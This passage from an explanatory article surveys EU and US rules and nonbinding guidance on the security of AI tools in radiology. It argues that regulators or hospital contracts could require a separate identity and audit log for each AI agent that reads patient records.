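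These requirements don't yet apply to diagnostic devices. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2027 as the date they would start to apply to AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028, so manufacturers should check the current text of the Act rather than rely on older guides.

Some tools will be exempt from the high-risk rules. Kotter and colleagues suggest that a program that arranges images on a radiologist's screen might count as performing a narrow procedural task. They are less comfortable exempting language models that tidy the wording of reports, because a plausible error can change a report's meaning and affect later decisions. They think tools that reorder the reading queue, such as the pulmonary-embolism tool, should count as high-risk because these tools can harm patients and may put some groups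 ahead of others. They ask the Commission to clarify how the Act treats such tools.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to all these tools, whatever their risk category. It requires a hospital to limit the personal data it uses to what is necessary for the purpose, and it has no general exemption for treatment like the one in HIPAA. A hospital can argue that treatment requires the whole record, but it must be able to justify that.

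### Guidance without legal force

The most specific advice on AI tools comes from nonbinding publications. NIST's 2020 guide to securing image archives, Special Publication 1800-24, would cover an AI server only as another system on the imaging network. NIST's draft paper on identity for AI agents addresses AI directly but doesn't yet include controls that a hospital could adopt.

The US health IT office goes further in *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT*, which suggests limiting an AI system to certain types of record or a certain period, as Duke did when it restricted Scout to two years of history. It also recommends logs that tie each request to a user, an agent and an organisation, and agreements that set out how a hospital can monitor and withdraw its trust in a vendor. The page lists these as things hospitals and vendors "may need to address". According to the page, discussions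 about how to align agent identity with HIPAA and FDA's rules are still under way, so a hospital that follows the advice can't assume it has met its legal duties.

*Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*, a white paper by Chen, Desjardins and colleagues (2025), gives security recommendations for radiology on behalf of two professional bodies, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and SIIM, a society for specialists in medical imaging informatics. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, it covers protecting imaging systems, training staff and recovering from attacks, and warns that AI and cloud systems can "create weak points". The societies thus treat AI as another reason for good general security. Hardner (2026) similarly reports in *Mitigating Cyber Risk* that an outside AI or cloud service can become a single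 point of failure if nobody actively manages it.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Manufacturers that submit a connected device to FDA | In force | No |
| FDA's cybersecurity guidance | No one | Current version dates from February 2026 | No |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals, insurers and business associates | In force | No |
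| Proposed revision of the Security Rule | No one yet | Final action projected for July 2027 | No, but HHS expects risk analyses to cover AI |
| HIPAA minimum necessary rule | Hospitals, insurers and business associates | In force; wider changes to the Privacy Rule take effect in January 2027 | No |
| Certification of FHIR interfaces | EHR developers that seek certification | In force | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers | In force | No |
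| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI | Adopted, but not yet applicable to medical devices | Yes, mainly on attacks against the model |
| NIST guide to securing PACS | No one | Published in 2020 | No |
| NIST paper on agent identity | No one | Draft | Yes, but not clinical |
| US health IT office's page on AI standards | No one | Available online | Yes |
| SIIM and American College of Radiology white paper | No one | Published in 2025 | Names AI as a source of risk |

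### Where one party's duty ends

FDA describes device security as a responsibility shared by manufacturers, hospitals and others. In practice, the division depends on who sets each permission. If the pulmonary-embolism tool comes with a default password, the manufacturer has not followed FDA's advice. If the tool supports certificates but the hospital's archive accepts any machine that uses the tool's AE title, the hospital is responsible, and HIPAA is the relevant law. If a certified EHR supports narrow scopes but the hospital grants a wildcard, the EHR vendor has still done what certification requires.

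FDA suggests that manufacturers list every network port a device uses, the direction of traffic and the approved destinations. It also suggests that they explain what the device logs and when security support will end. A hospital could use the network details to write firewall rules that let the tool communicate only with its router. Manufacturers often provide such information in a standard form, the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security, which a hospital can request before it signs a contract.

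The manufacturer can describe what access an AI tool needs, and the EHR vendor can offer matching scopes. But even when the form is complete, no US rule requires anyone to compare the two for each tool and remove any excess access. The nearest equivalent is the Security Rule's general duty to analyse and reduce risks, which a hospital could satisfy without examining any single tool in that detail.

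### Should AI tools have access rules of their own?

General rules last longer than AI-specific ones. HHS wrote "software programs" into the Security Rule more than twenty years ago, and that wording covers today's agents without amendment, but the US requirement for model cards lasted less than three years. General rules also avoid disputes about what counts as AI. Kotter and colleagues describe compliance with the AI Act as resource-intensive, and even specialists in the field are asking the European Commission which radiology tools the Act covers.

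The archives that exposed patient data to strangers lacked ordinary authentication, and a rule about AI would not have secured them. A hospital with limited money would probably protect more patients by requiring certificates to connect to its image archive than by documenting its AI tools in a new format.

General rules rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI agents. The treatment exemption assumes that a professional decides what to read and is accountable for that choice. When an agent decides, the doctor may never know which records it opened. General logging requirements have a similar weakness, because a hospital might meet them by logging the activity of a shared service account.

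Products still differ in how they record that an agent is acting for a doctor, and a law that named one method now could force hospitals to keep it after a better one appeared. A regulator could instead require a separate identity for each AI tool and a log that records both the tool and the person it acted for, without specifying the method. An inspector could check both in an afternoon, and OAuth's token exchange and separate certificates already make them possible.

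Such a rule would matter most for agents that can read much of the patient record, including those that medical device rules don't cover. Until a regulator adopts one, a hospital can put the same two requirements in its contracts with AI vendors.
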